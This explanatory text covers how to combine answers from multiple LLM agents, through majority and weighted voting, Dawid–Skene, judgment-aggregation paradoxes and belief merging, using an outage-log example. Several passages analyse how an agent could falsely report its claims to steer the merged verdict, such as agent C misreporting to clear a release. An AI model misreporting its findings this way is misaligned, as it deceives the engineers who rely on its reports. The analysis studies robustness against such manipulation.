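Voting sometimes works. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) had seven models check whether product descriptions supported claims such as "the color is silver". Each model used three prompts, making 21 judges. The panel was worth only about 2.6 effective votes, hardly more than Kohli's, but its majority vote was still right on 95.2% of 12,726 products, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge.

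That comparison favors the panel, however. The researchers started with an automatically generated label for each product and called in an expert only when the panel disagreed with it. When the panel agreed, which was 88.9% of the time, they accepted the label as correct. An expert who rechecked 400 of these labels overturned 12. In those 12 cases the panel had received credit for a mistake, and any judge that dissented may have lost credit for being right. If this happened often enough, it could account for the whole three-point lead.

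The study is better evidence on how to choose a panel. Three different models using one prompt scored 91.8% on average, and one model using three prompts scored 89.9%. The correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 when they shared a model and 0.34 when they used different models. Among six models of similar accuracy, Chen found that combining answers from three of them beat combining three answers from the best model by 2.7 points on average.

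Voting can also help more when there are many ways to be wrong. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), one model wrote 12 candidate answers to each problem and a group of different models chose among them. The group did better than a vote among the first model's own answers on all seven benchmarks, by 0.5 to 20 points. When a problem has thousands of possible wrong answers, agents that make mistakes may choose different ones, while those that are right agree. When agents can only accept or reject a claim, all those that are wrong give the same answer.

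### Weighted voting

The votes of more accurate agents should count for more. For a yes-or-no claim, the best weight for an agent with accuracy a is log(a/(1 − a)), provided that the agents' errors are independent and both answers were equally likely at the start. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, prove a version for any number of possible answers. An agent that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, so the stronger agent outvotes two of the weaker ones but not three. If all the agents are equally accurate, the best rule is an ordinary majority vote.

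Weighting the votes can't undo correlated errors. When Kohli weighted the nine judges by their accuracy on labeled questions, the panel's score on MNLI rose only from 72.0% to 72.2%.

Weighting also requires knowing how accurate each agent is. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to estimate this without an answer key. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Take the majority answer to each question as a provisional truth.
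2. Estimate each agent's accuracy from how often it matches that answer.
3. Vote again, giving more weight to the agents that seem more accurate.
4. Repeat the estimates and the vote until they stop changing.

The full method keeps a probability for each possible answer, rather than a single provisional answer, and a separate error rate for each type of mistake.

It may seem odd that agreement can reveal accuracy, but it does if errors are independent. On yes-or-no questions, agents i and j agree when both are right or both are wrong. If P<sub>ij</sub> is how often they agree, a little algebra gives

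$$2P_{ij} - 1 = (2a_i - 1)(2a_j - 1)$$

Three agents give three such equations, one for each pair, which is enough to solve for their three accuracies. If the agents are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, the first and second agree in 74% of cases, the first and third in 66%, and the second and third in 62%. Solving the equations with these agreement rates gives back the original accuracies.

Now suppose that one agent is right 90% of the time, and that the other two are twins: they run on the same model, always give the same answer, and are right 70% of the time. The better agent agrees with the twins in 66% of cases. The same equations now give estimated accuracies of 100% for the twins and 66% for the better agent, so the weighted vote will ignore the better agent. The Dawid–Skene method makes the same error at its first step, because the twins are always the majority.

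In *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026), 13 agents built on five small open models answered 160 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Six of the agents used the weakest model and scored between 0.43 and 0.49, while four used the strongest and scored between 0.76 and 0.83. A majority vote scored 0.624. Dawid–Skene scored 0.500 because it rated the six weak agents as the most reliable and gave their most common answer on 98.8% of the questions. With 13 simulated agents whose errors were independent, Dawid–Skene scored 0.992 and majority voting scored 0.978.

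Ai and colleagues use patterns of agreement differently. They started from the "surprisingly popular" rule, which chooses the answer that gets more votes than people expected. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues illustrate it with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 80% of people answer yes. They expect nearly everyone to agree, and the 20% who know that the capital is Harrisburg expect most people to get it wrong. On average, people predict that 92% will answer yes. "No" therefore gets 20% of the votes when people expected 8%, so the rule correctly chooses it.

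Groups of LLMs seldom include a minority that knows the answer and expects the others to miss it. Ai and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, majority voting has the advantage over the surprisingly popular rule. Their own rule, Inverse Surprising Popularity, changes how it predicts each agent's vote from the others' votes to make a better answer stand out more. They also weight votes by each agent's accuracy, which they estimate from agreement between agents. Both approaches beat majority voting in their tests. But their main proofs assume independent errors, and the rules did less well on Berti-Equille's agents. Inverse Surprising Popularity scored 0.639 on the MMLU questions, slightly above majority voting, but 0.526 on a test built around popular misconceptions, where majority voting scored 0.650.

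### Counting a group of similar agents as one vote

Berti-Equille's method, BP-TD, adds a correction to Dawid–Skene that makes agents in the same group share one vote, so each agent in a group of six has a weight w<sub>i</sub> of 1/6. The system can group agents by the model they run on, as recorded in their provenance, or by how often they give the same answer.

The method then alternates between two updates. The first updates b<sub>q</sub>(v), the probability that v is the right answer to question q:

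$$\log b_q(v) = c_q + \sum_i w_i \times \begin{cases} \mathbb{E}[\log a_i] & \text{if agent } i \text{ answered } v \\ \mathbb{E}[\log(1-a_i)] - \log(K-1) & \text{if it gave another answer} \end{cases}$$

Here a<sub>i</sub> is the agent's accuracy, 𝔼 is an average over the current uncertainty about that accuracy, K is the number of possible answers, and c<sub>q</sub> makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer gets credit from the agents that chose it, in proportion to their weights and estimated accuracies.

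The other update revises the accuracies, using y<sub>iq</sub> for agent i's answer to question q:

$$\alpha_i = \alpha_0 + \sum_q b_q(y_{iq}), \qquad \beta_i = \beta_0 + \sum_q \left(1 - b_q(y_{iq})\right)$$

α<sub>i</sub> is in effect a count of the agent's probably correct answers, and β<sub>i</sub> a count of its probably wrong ones. Each starts from a small initial value. The agent's estimated accuracy is α<sub>i</sub>/(α<sub>i</sub> + β<sub>i</sub>).

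All agents have the same estimated accuracy in the first round, so that round is a weighted vote. Suppose the six weak agents answer A, the four strong ones and one of the remaining three answer B, and the last two answer C and D. A wins an ordinary vote 6 to 5, but B wins the weighted vote, with two votes to one each for A, C and D.

On the 160 MMLU questions, BP-TD scored 0.716 without using any labeled answers, while majority voting scored 0.624. On 10,000 questions, BP-TD scored 0.707 and majority voting scored 0.674. Nearly all the gain came from the weights. Without them, repeating the two updates lowered the score from 0.624 to 0.513, because each round raised the estimated accuracy of the six weak agents.

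The method hurts accuracy when the largest group of similar agents is also the best. Berti-Equille tried hundreds of smaller selections from the 13 agents. On MMLU, BP-TD beat majority voting in 98% of the random selections where the largest group was weaker than the other agents, but lost in 84% of those where the largest group was the strongest. The same could happen with the outage log: if A and B ran on the same model and C on another, the two votes to accept p would count as one, and C's misreading of the timestamp would tie the vote.

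Berti-Equille looked for a way to distinguish the two situations using only the agents' answers and didn't find one. But choosing the agent that did best on 20 labeled questions beat every voting rule on three of the four benchmarks. On the fourth, nearly every agent was right about nearly everything. On the 160 MMLU questions, choosing the best agent this way scored about 0.805, compared with 0.711 for BP-TD.

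A company that has already confirmed the causes of 20 past outages could test its agents in the same way. Twenty cases were enough here partly because the agents' MMLU scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.83. That many cases would not reliably separate an agent that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 85% of the time. Choosing the less accurate one would do little harm, though, and Chen found that agents this close in accuracy are worth combining.

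## Voting on claims that depend on one another

Majority votes on several connected claims can contradict one another, which can't happen with a vote on a single claim. In the outage example, majorities accept p (the release was live before the first error) and q (the errors came from changed code) but reject r (the release caused the outage), although each agent follows the rule that r is true if and only if p and q are both true.

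### A paradox from the courts

Legal scholars noticed this problem in courts with several judges. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) retells the standard example, from Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if a contract forbade some action and the defendant did it. One judge believes both. Another believes the contract forbade the action but the defendant didn't do it. The third believes the defendant did it but no contract forbade it. If the judges vote on liability, the defendant wins by two votes to one. If they vote on the two underlying questions and apply the law to the results, the defendant loses.

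Kornhauser and Sager described the problem in 1986, and Kornhauser later named it the doctrinal paradox. In 2001 the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that any group that bases its decisions on reasons can face it, and he called the general problem the discursive dilemma.

Majority voting can produce a contradiction whenever the agenda includes three or more claims that conflict only when taken together. The claims "p", "q" and "not r" are an example, because any two of them are compatible. Two majorities always have an agent in common, so they can accept two contradictory claims only if that agent contradicts itself. Three majorities need not have an agent in common, and in the outage example they don't.

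### The impossibility theorem

A different way of counting the votes doesn't help. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that, for claims connected like these, no merge rule can meet all four of these conditions:

- The rule works for every combination of reports, as long as each agent's own claims are complete and consistent.
- The shared state is always complete and consistent.
- The verdict on each claim depends only on the agents' verdicts on that claim, and the standard is the same for every claim.
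- All agents count equally.

Majority voting meets every condition except consistency, which fails in the outage example because the shared state accepts p and q but rejects r.

For three agents, the outage example proves the theorem. If all agents count equally and the same standard applies to every claim, the rule can depend only on how many agents accept a claim. An agent that rejects "r" accepts "not r". If two votes are enough, "p", "q" and "not r" all enter the shared state, and they contradict one another. If two votes are not enough, "p" stays out, so "not p" must go in to make the state complete, even though only C accepts it. One vote must then be enough for any claim, so "r" also goes in because A accepts it. But "r" contradicts "not p".

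Dropping the equal-weight condition doesn't help much, because Franz Dietrich and List proved in 2007 that only two kinds of rule meet the other three. One kind always copies the claims of one fixed agent, and the other always records the opposite of a fixed agent's claims. Their theorem applies if the agenda contains three or more claims that can't all be true, though any smaller group of them can. It must also be possible to remove the conflict by reversing an even number of those claims. The outage claims qualify, because reversing "p" and "q" leaves "not p", "not q" and "not r", which are consistent.

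Copying one agent's judgments may be a sensible rule for software, although copying one judge would be unacceptable in a court. Slavkovik (2016) points out in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* that a good rule for software agents needn't have the properties people want in law or politics. If a designer has good evidence that one agent is the most accurate, copying it guarantees a consistent shared state and may also give the best one. A designer who wants to use the other agents' findings has to relax one of the other conditions.

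### Ways out

These rules all avoid the contradiction, but they give different shared states for A, B and C:

| Merge rule | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on the premises, derive r | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| Vote on r only | no verdict | no verdict | rejected |
| Priority order r, p, q | accepted | rejected | rejected |
| Priority order r, q, p | rejected | accepted | rejected |
| Require more than two thirds | open | open | open |

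In premise-based voting, the agents decide p and q by majority vote, and a program then works out r from the rule. The result is always consistent if the premises are logically independent, but the verdict on r doesn't depend only on the votes on r and can even contradict all of them. If the rule had three premises and each of three agents rejected a different one, every premise would pass by two votes to one, and the system would accept a conclusion that all three agents reject.

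Bovens and Rabinowicz point out in *Democracy and Argument* that the result also depends on which claims count as premises. Suppose the release had also changed a settings file, so that q would be true if the fault was in either the rewritten function or the settings. One agent blames the function, another blames the settings and the third blames neither. A vote on q passes two to one. But if the agents vote on the function and the settings separately, each vote fails two to one, so q is rejected.

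List adds that an agent can manipulate premise-based voting. If C were trying to clear the release, it could falsely report that it rejects q. Its vote and B's would then defeat q, and therefore r. An agent that only reads a log has little reason to do this, but one instructed to defend the release might.

In conclusion-based voting, the agents vote only on r. The shared state then contains no explanation for the result, and B and C clear the release for different reasons. An engineer who reads only "r: rejected" can't tell which reason to investigate.

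With a priority order, the system goes through the claims one at a time. It records the majority's verdict on each claim unless that would contradict its earlier verdicts, in which case it records what those verdicts imply. If the order is r, p, q, the system rejects r and accepts p, so it has to reject q, which gives B's account. The order r, q, p gives C's account, and starting with p and q gives A's. Whoever sets the order can choose which agent's account the system adopts. A fixed order is easier to defend if there is a reason for it, such as starting with the claims on which the log is clearest.

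The other option is to leave some claims open by accepting a claim only if it gets more than two thirds of the votes. Fewer than a third of the agents then reject each accepted claim. If "p", "q" and "not r" all passed, the agents who rejected at least one of them would be fewer than the whole group, so some agent would have to accept all three and contradict itself. If exactly two thirds of the votes is enough, all three claims can pass without any agent contradicting itself, as happens with A, B and C.

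With three agents, this threshold requires unanimity, so the system would leave p, q and r all open. In a larger group, p and q can pass while r stays open, even though the rule says that r follows from them. This happens, for example, when three of four agents accept p, three accept q, and only two accept both. List reports that if the shared state must include everything its claims imply, and the other conditions still hold, it can contain only what every member of some fixed group of agents accepts.

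Majority voting gives consistent results when an odd number of agents can be lined up so that, for every claim, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. The majority then agrees on every claim with the middle agent, whose views are consistent. A, B and C can't be lined up this way. Only A accepts r, so A would have to stand at one end. With B in the middle, the pattern breaks on q, and with C in the middle, it breaks on p.

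### How often each rule finds the truth

If r is either true or false, we can compare premise-based and conclusion-based voting by how often each gets r right. Suppose each of three agents is right about each premise 70% of the time, whether the premise is true or false, and all their errors are independent. By the jury theorem's formula, a majority is right about a given premise 78.4% of the time.

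When both premises hold, premise-based voting has to get both right, which happens 0.784 × 0.784 = 61% of the time. A single agent accepts r only if it gets both premises right, which happens 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, and a majority vote among three such agents is also right about 49% of the time. The other cases work out in a similar way:

| True situation | Premise-based voting right about r | Conclusion-based voting right about r |
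|---|---|---|
| Both premises hold | 61% | 49% |
| Exactly one holds | 83% | 89% |
| Neither holds | 95% | 98% |

With three agents, the two rules give different results only when one agent accepts both premises and the other two each reject a different one, as happens with A, B and C. Premise-based voting then accepts r and conclusion-based voting rejects it. This split occurs 13.0% of the time when both premises are true, 5.6% when exactly one is true and 2.4% when neither is, which accounts for the gaps in the table.

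Conclusion-based voting does better when r is false partly because agents can be right about r by accident. If neither premise holds, an agent that wrongly accepts one of them will still correctly reject r. Bovens and Rabinowicz therefore distinguish reaching the truth for the right reasons from reaching it for any reason. Premise-based voting gets both premises right 61% of the time in every row of the table, while under conclusion-based voting a majority of agents are right about both premises only 49% of the time.

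The reasons for a conclusion matter if anyone will use them. Hartmann and Sprenger (2011), in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, give the example of an employer who rightly turns down an unsuitable applicant but gives a false reason, which the applicant can contest. They prove that, under certain assumptions, premise-based voting is better than a wide class of other rules at getting every claim right. Every claim in a shared state usually needs to be right, since other programs and engineers may act on the premises p or q as well as the conclusion r.

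If only r matters, the better rule depends on how often the premises are true. If each premise is true half the time, independently of the other, premise-based voting is right about r in 80.7% of cases and conclusion-based voting in 80.9%. When the votes split as they do between A, B and C, each premise has a probability of 0.7, because two of the three votes cancel out. Both premises therefore hold with a probability of 0.49, so accepting r is about as likely to be wrong as right. Bovens and Rabinowicz find that conclusion-based voting tends to do better when the group is small, the voters are not very accurate and the premises are usually false, and that premise-based voting does better in most other cases.

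Adding agents can make conclusion-based voting much worse. If both premises hold and each agent is right about each premise less than about 71% of the time (the square root of one half), each agent has less than an even chance of getting both right. List (2002) proves in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* that conclusion-based voting then becomes almost certain to fail as the group grows. When agents are right about each premise 60% of the time, three agents are right about r in 42% of cases by premise-based voting and 30% by conclusion-based voting. With 25 agents, the figures are 72% and 7%.

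### False alarms and misses

Premise-based voting accepts r more readily, so it produces more false alarms (blaming a release that was not at fault) and fewer misses (clearing a release that was). Alabert and Farré (2018), in *The doctrinal paradox*, compare the rules by weighting each kind of error. They measure false alarms when exactly one premise holds, the case where false alarms are most common. If the two errors have equal weight, premise-based voting is better for every odd number of agents and any accuracy above one half.

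With three agents, conclusion-based voting does better than premise-based voting only if the share of the total weight on false alarms exceeds a single agent's accuracy. For agents that are right 70% of the time, a false alarm has to count more than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as much as a miss. The earlier figures give the same ratio, since premise-based voting avoids 13.0 misses per 100 guilty releases and adds 5.6 false alarms per 100 cases where exactly one premise holds.

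The weights have to reflect how often each situation arises as well as how much harm each error does. Suppose that both premises hold in 20 of 100 outages and exactly one holds in the other 80. Premise-based voting then avoids about 2.6 misses and adds about 4.4 false alarms, so it makes more mistakes about r overall. But suppose also that withdrawing the release takes ten minutes of downtime and saves an hour if the release caused the outage. Each false alarm then adds 10 minutes of downtime and each miss adds 50. Premise-based voting saves about 130 minutes by avoiding misses and loses about 44 to false alarms, so it is the better choice here despite making more mistakes.

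Alabert and Farré also propose a compromise that accepts r if the agents who accept both premises outnumber those who reject p and also outnumber those who reject q. With three or five agents, it gives the same results as conclusion-based voting. Suppose three of seven agents accept both premises, two accept only p and two accept only q. The compromise accepts r, because the three who accept both premises outnumber the two who reject p and the two who reject q. Conclusion-based voting rejects r by four votes to three.

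### Dependent errors and AI agents

All of these figures assume that an agent's error on one premise doesn't affect its judgment of the other. List shows that if each agent is right about p exactly when it is right about q, the two rules always give the same result. An LLM agent that decides early that the release is at fault may interpret the evidence on both premises to fit that conclusion, which would make the two rules agree more often. The agents may also make the same errors as one another, and then premise-based voting can produce a large majority for the wrong answer on a premise.

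In the outage example, premise-based voting confines the effect of C's misread timestamp to the vote on p, where A and B outvote C. In a vote on r, the same mistake helps to clear the release of blame. But the vote on q also passes by two to one, although entry 23 doesn't settle q. The shared state would then record the release as the cause of the outage, with no sign that the evidence for q was weak.

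Experiments with LLM agents suggest that voting on final answers works less well when the answers take many steps to reach. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran LLM agents repeatedly on multi-step tasks. A majority vote among three runs raised accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, compared with 5 to 17 points in earlier work where models answered in a single turn. An early wrong action often committed an agent to the wrong course, so several runs reached the same wrong answer. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but left about 40% of the questions unanswered. The experiment compared only final answers, so it did not test whether voting on intermediate steps would have caught the early mistakes.

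*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) checks the agents' intermediate steps instead of voting on them. It merges duplicate lines of reasoning, then examines the critical points where the remaining ones diverge, such as entry 17 for A and C.

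## Merging whole sets of claims under a rule

The voting rules above decide p, q and r separately or in a fixed order, then use the rule linking them to fill in or correct the rest. In belief merging, a branch of logic and computer science, each agent instead submits a whole set of claims that don't contradict each other. The designer adds an integrity constraint, a rule that the result must obey, such as "r if and only if p and q". A merging operator then returns whatever obeys the constraint and is closest overall to the agents' sets. Unlike belief revision, a related field in which new information takes precedence over old beliefs, merging gives no source strict precedence.

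The operator works with scenarios, each of which makes every claim either true or false. In the outage example, four scenarios obey the rule: p, q and r all hold, only p holds, only q holds, or none of them holds. A's set of claims matches the first scenario, B's the second and C's the third. An agent that leaves a claim open allows more than one scenario.

Merging can recover conclusions that a vote misses. *An Introduction to Belief Merging and its Links with Judgment Aggregation* (Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, 2017) gives an example in which two agents know only that p or q is true, and a third knows only that p is true or q is false. None of them can tell whether p is true, so all three abstain in a vote on p. But p is true in every scenario that fits what all three agents know, so a merge accepts it.

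### Conditions on a merge

Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2011), in *Logic Based Merging*, set out nine conditions for a reasonable operator, numbered IC0 to IC8 (IC stands for "integrity constraint"):

- **IC0 and IC1:** The result obeys the constraint, and it is consistent as long as the constraint is.
- **IC2:** If all the agents' sets are compatible with one another and with the constraint, the result is everything they claim plus the constraint.
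- **IC3:** Wording doesn't matter. Sets with the same meaning give the same result.
- **IC4:** When two agents' sets both obey the constraint, the operator favors neither. The result is compatible with both sets or with neither.
- **IC5 and IC6:** If two groups merge their sets separately and the results have scenarios in common, merging everyone together gives exactly those scenarios.
- **IC7 and IC8:** If the designer tightens the constraint and some of the chosen scenarios still obey it, the operator returns exactly those.

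The last pair is useful when someone checks a claim after the merge. Suppose an operator returns the scenarios of A, B and C. An engineer then converts the timestamp in entry 17 and adds p to the constraint. This rules out C's scenario, and the operator must return A's and B's.

Konieczny and Pino Pérez prove that an operator meets all nine conditions exactly when it selects scenarios using suitable rankings. Each group of agents has a ranking of all scenarios by plausibility, with ties allowed, and the operator returns the highest-ranked scenarios that obey the constraint. The rankings for different groups must also be consistent with each other. For example, if two groups both rank one scenario above another, the combined group must do so too. A designer can start by choosing a way to rank scenarios. Because the ranking doesn't depend on the constraint, tightening the constraint removes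 candidates without reordering the rest.

None of this contradicts the impossibility theorem for voting, because a merging operator doesn't decide each claim from the votes on that claim alone. A good rule probably shouldn't. In another example from Everaere and colleagues, six agents judge five claims, a to e, and a sixth claim that at least one of the five is false. All six accept the sixth claim, five accept each of b, c, d and e, and four accept a. These majorities conflict, and the natural remedy is to reject a, which has the least support. Now suppose the votes on a stay the same, but the four agents who accept a also accept b to e and reject the sixth claim, while the other two reject a to e and accept the sixth. The majorities are now consistent, so the group should accept a.

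### Counting the differences

The usual way to rank scenarios is to count the claims on which a scenario differs from an agent's set, a number known as the Hamming distance. If the agent allows several scenarios, the nearest one counts. The simplest operator, the sum rule, adds up the distances and returns the scenarios with the smallest total:

| Scenario | Distance from A | From B | From C | Total |
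|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both premises hold | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Only p holds | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Only q holds | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Neither holds | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Three scenarios tie, so the operator's result is only that one of the three agents is right. That is slightly more informative than marking every claim as conflicting, since it rules out the scenario where neither premise holds. But p, q and r all stay open, and a system that needs a single answer has to add a rule for breaking ties. The majority position (accept p, accept q, reject r) differs from each agent on only one claim, so its total of 3 would be the lowest if the constraint allowed it.

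The result improves if the agents are more honest about what the log leaves open. Suppose A and B accept p but leave q and r open, while C reports as before. The scenarios "both premises hold" and "only p holds" then total 2 each, and the others total 3 and 4. The operator therefore accepts p and leaves q and r open, which is what the log supports.

That good result is partly luck, however. Conal Duddy and Ashley Piggins object that the Hamming distance counts some disagreements twice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* explains. If two agents agree on q and differ on p, they may have to differ on r as well, which makes the distance 2 although they have only one real dispute. In the case just described, C's vote for q and its vote against r cancel out, even though C rejected r only because it misread the timestamp.

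Duddy and Piggins propose counting the smallest number of logically coherent changes that turn one set into another. In the outage example, this is the same as counting differences on p and q alone. With the original reports from A, B and C, the totals become 2 for "both premises hold", 3 for "only p", 3 for "only q" and 4 for "neither". This breaks the tie, and the system blames the release, as it would with premise-based voting. If A and B leave q open, C's vote alone is enough for the system to accept q. So the outcome can depend on which differences the system counts, and the rule linking the claims doesn't determine that choice.

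### Compromises that no agent believed

The sum rule minimizes the total disagreement. Another rule, Gmax, starts with the agent that is furthest from the scenario. It lists the distances from largest to smallest, prefers the scenario whose largest distance is smaller, and uses the next distance on the list to break ties. (An operator that looked only at the largest distance would fail IC6, because it would ignore everyone but the most dissatisfied agent.)

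For A, B and C, Gmax gives the same three-way tie as the sum rule. The two rules differ if two agents accept all three claims and one rejects all three:

| Scenario | Distances | Total | Largest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both premises hold | 0, 0, 3 | 3 | 3, 0, 0 |
| Only p holds | 2, 2, 1 | 5 | 2, 2, 1 |
| Only q holds | 2, 2, 1 | 5 | 2, 2, 1 |
| Neither holds | 3, 3, 0 | 6 | 3, 3, 0 |

The sum rule accepts everything. Gmax returns the two scenarios in which exactly one premise holds, although no agent believed either of them.

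A compromise like this makes sense when the agents disagree about what they want. Konieczny and Pino Pérez imagine four co-owners of an apartment block. Two want a swimming pool, a tennis court and a parking lot, but building any two of these would raise the rent. The third owner wants nothing built and no rent increase, and the fourth wants the court and the parking lot without an increase. Under the sum rule, the owners build all three and the rent goes up. With Gmax, they build only the court or only the parking lot, so the rent doesn't rise, which is arguably fairer.

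The case is weaker for questions of fact, since the cause of an outage doesn't depend on how dissatisfied the most isolated agent is. The Stanford Encyclopedia offers a defense with an example of two equally reliable financial experts, one who predicts that four shares will all rise and one who predicts that they will all fall. An operator like Gmax returns the six scenarios in which exactly two rise. The defense is that each expert may be half right, which is reasonable if the experts judged each share separately, but not if each prediction came from a single view of the whole market.

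A little probability makes this more precise. Suppose that each agent is right about each premise with probability a, that all the errors are independent, and that every scenario was equally likely at the start. If the agents give N verdicts on the premises and a scenario s contradicts D(s) of them, then

$$P(\text{reports} \mid s) = a^{N-D(s)}\,(1-a)^{D(s)}$$

When a is above one half, the scenario with the smallest D is the most probable. So under these assumptions, the sum rule picks the most probable scenario when it counts only the premises.

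If two agents accept everything, one rejects everything, and each is right 70% of the time, both premises hold with probability 49%, only p with 21%, only q with 21%, and neither with 9%. Gmax rules out the most likely case, that both hold. Its compromise, that exactly one holds, still has a 42% chance of being true, and would be more likely than both holding if the agents were right less than two thirds of the time. But if each agent tends to be right about both premises or wrong about both, the compromise will almost never be true.

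### Unequal and unknown reliability

If some agents are known to be more reliable, the operator can multiply each agent's distances by a weight before adding them. Even a small difference in weight can decide the result. If A has a weight of 1.1 and B and C have weights of 1, A's scenario totals 4, while B's and C's total 4.2 each, so the system adopts A's whole account. The result is less sensitive to the weights when the system counts only the premises. B's account then wins only if B's weight exceeds the weights of A and C combined.

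Often nobody knows how reliable the agents are. Liberatore, in *Belief merging in absence of reliability information*, argues that this is different from knowing that they are equally reliable. Suppose two sources rate how unlikely three scenarios are, from 0 to 3. The first gives X, Y and Z ratings of 3, 1 and 0, and the second gives 0, 1 and 3. With equal weights, the totals are 3, 2 and 3, so Y is the least unlikely. If the first source is known to be twice as reliable, the totals become 6, 3 and 3, and Y ties with Z. Learning more about the sources has made the conclusion less definite, and Liberatore takes this as a sign that the assumption of equality was unjustified. New evidence can reasonably make someone less certain, so the example doesn't settle the matter, but it does show that equal weights are a substantial assumption.

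Liberatore's remedy is to try every possible set of weights and accept only what holds under all of them. For A, B and C, this gives the same three scenarios as before. For the two agents who accept everything and the one who rejects everything, it gives no information, because weights of 1, 1 and 2 make all four scenarios tie at 6.

This method also ignores how many agents hold each view, so adding a copy of an agent never changes the result. That helps when several agents run on the same model and repeat one another's mistakes, but it also means that ten agents that reached the same view independently count for no more than one. The majority matters again if the designer sets a limit on how much more reliable one agent can be than another.

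In an intermediate case, one source is reliable about everything, but nobody knows which. Liberatore gives the example of a cardiologist, a lung specialist and an allergist who disagree about a patient. Whoever specializes in the actual illness is probably right about all the symptoms. The operator then gives each source in turn a very large weight and collects the results. It returns only scenarios that at least one source considers possible, if any of these obey the constraint. With two agents accepting everything and one rejecting everything, it returns "both premises hold" and "neither holds", and excludes the compromises that Gmax returned. This suits the outage example if one agent is probably right about everything, but is a poor fit if each agent is likely to have made a mistake about a different entry.

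### Does merging find the truth?

Most work on merging aims to represent the group's beliefs fairly. Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2010), in *The Epistemic View of Belief Merging*, ask when merging will also identify the true scenario. They assume that the agents are independent and equally reliable, and that each is more likely to include the true scenario in its set of possible scenarios than any particular false one. They prove that, as the group grows, the true scenario becomes almost certain to appear in more agents' sets than any other.

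An operator that picks the scenario appearing in the most sets will therefore find the truth in the limit. This operator is the sum rule with the drastic distance, which is 0 if the agent allows the scenario and 1 if it doesn't. With the Hamming distance, both the sum rule and Gmax can fail, however many agents there are.

Suppose that neither premise holds, and that out of every ten agents, four say neither holds, three accept only p, and three accept everything. The true scenario has the most supporters, but its Hamming total is 12 per ten agents, against 10 for "only p holds", which lies between the other two. Adding more agents in the same proportions doesn't change the result, so the sum rule will still choose "only p holds".

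The Hamming distance is still worth using. Six of the ten agents are wrong about p, and if most agents were right about each premise, the sum rule counting the premises would also find the truth. The drastic distance has a serious drawback too, because it treats an agent wrong about one claim out of twenty the same as one wrong about all twenty. With that many claims, few agents are likely to submit identical sets, so the counts of identical sets may be too small to be useful.

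The paper also estimates how many agents the drastic distance needs, using 1,000 simulated groups for each setting. With ten claims, there are 1,024 scenarios. If each agent includes the true scenario 70% of the time and each false one 40% of the time, fewer than 50 agents find the truth in more than 90% of cases. With seven claims and agents that include the true scenario 90% of the time, the group needs about 40 agents if they include each false scenario 60% of the time, and about 800 if they include each one 85% of the time. But these simulated agents make independent errors. If most agents share the same mistake, merging will select a wrong scenario, as voting would.

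### Cost and misreporting

Each extra independent claim doubles the number of scenarios. The outage example has four, but 30 independent premises would give more than a billion. Without a constraint, the sum rule with the Hamming distance is a majority vote on each claim, which is quick to compute. With a constraint, finding the best scenario can be very slow for a large set of connected claims. Trying every weighting can take even longer, because the number of weightings to consider can grow exponentially, as Liberatore proves.

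The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an alternative that takes less computation, the average-voter rule. It considers only the sets that the agents submitted and picks the one with the smallest total distance from the others. With three agents, this requires only three comparisons, however many claims there are. The result is always a set that some agent submitted, so the rule also avoids compromises that nobody believed.

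An agent can sometimes get a better result by misreporting its claims. Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2007), in *The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging*, give the example of three friends planning a holiday, one of whom, Marie, would be happy with any of three options. If she reports all three, the merged result includes an option she doesn't want, but if she leaves one out, it includes only options she likes. They prove that misreporting can't help under the sum rule if the agent's claims allow only one scenario and the agent cares only about getting that scenario into the result, but that it can still help under Gmax with the Hamming distance.

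Despite this protection, an agent that cares only about the final decision can sometimes gain by lying. Suppose C, whose set allows only one scenario, wants to clear the release and doesn't care how. If it falsely reports that neither premise holds, the totals become 5 for "both premises hold", 3 for "only p", 5 for "only q" and 4 for "neither". The sum rule picks "only p holds", which clears the release. C gets the decision it wanted, but by the measures used in the proof it has lost, because its own account is no longer in the result.

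### A test with language models

Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, tested merging on the task of summarizing many critics' reviews of a film without hiding their disagreements. For about 40% of the films, critics directly contradicted one another on at least one aspect, such as the script or the pacing.

In the merging method, a large model, Qwen2.5-72B, first read each review and recorded the critic's opinion on seven aspects. A program then merged these opinions by minimizing the distance to all the critics, and averaged the results if several tied. Only then did a language model turn the merged opinions into prose, so it never had to decide whose view should prevail. The main comparison was Fusion-of-N, in which a model received all the reviews and combined them itself. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored the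 summaries from 1 to 10 on several criteria. These are the scores for preserving the contrast between critics, with the same fusion method producing the final text in both columns:

| Model | Fusion of the reviews | Merging, then fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.18 | 6.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.25 | 6.77 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.68 | 6.75 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.36 | 6.53 |
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 5.35 |

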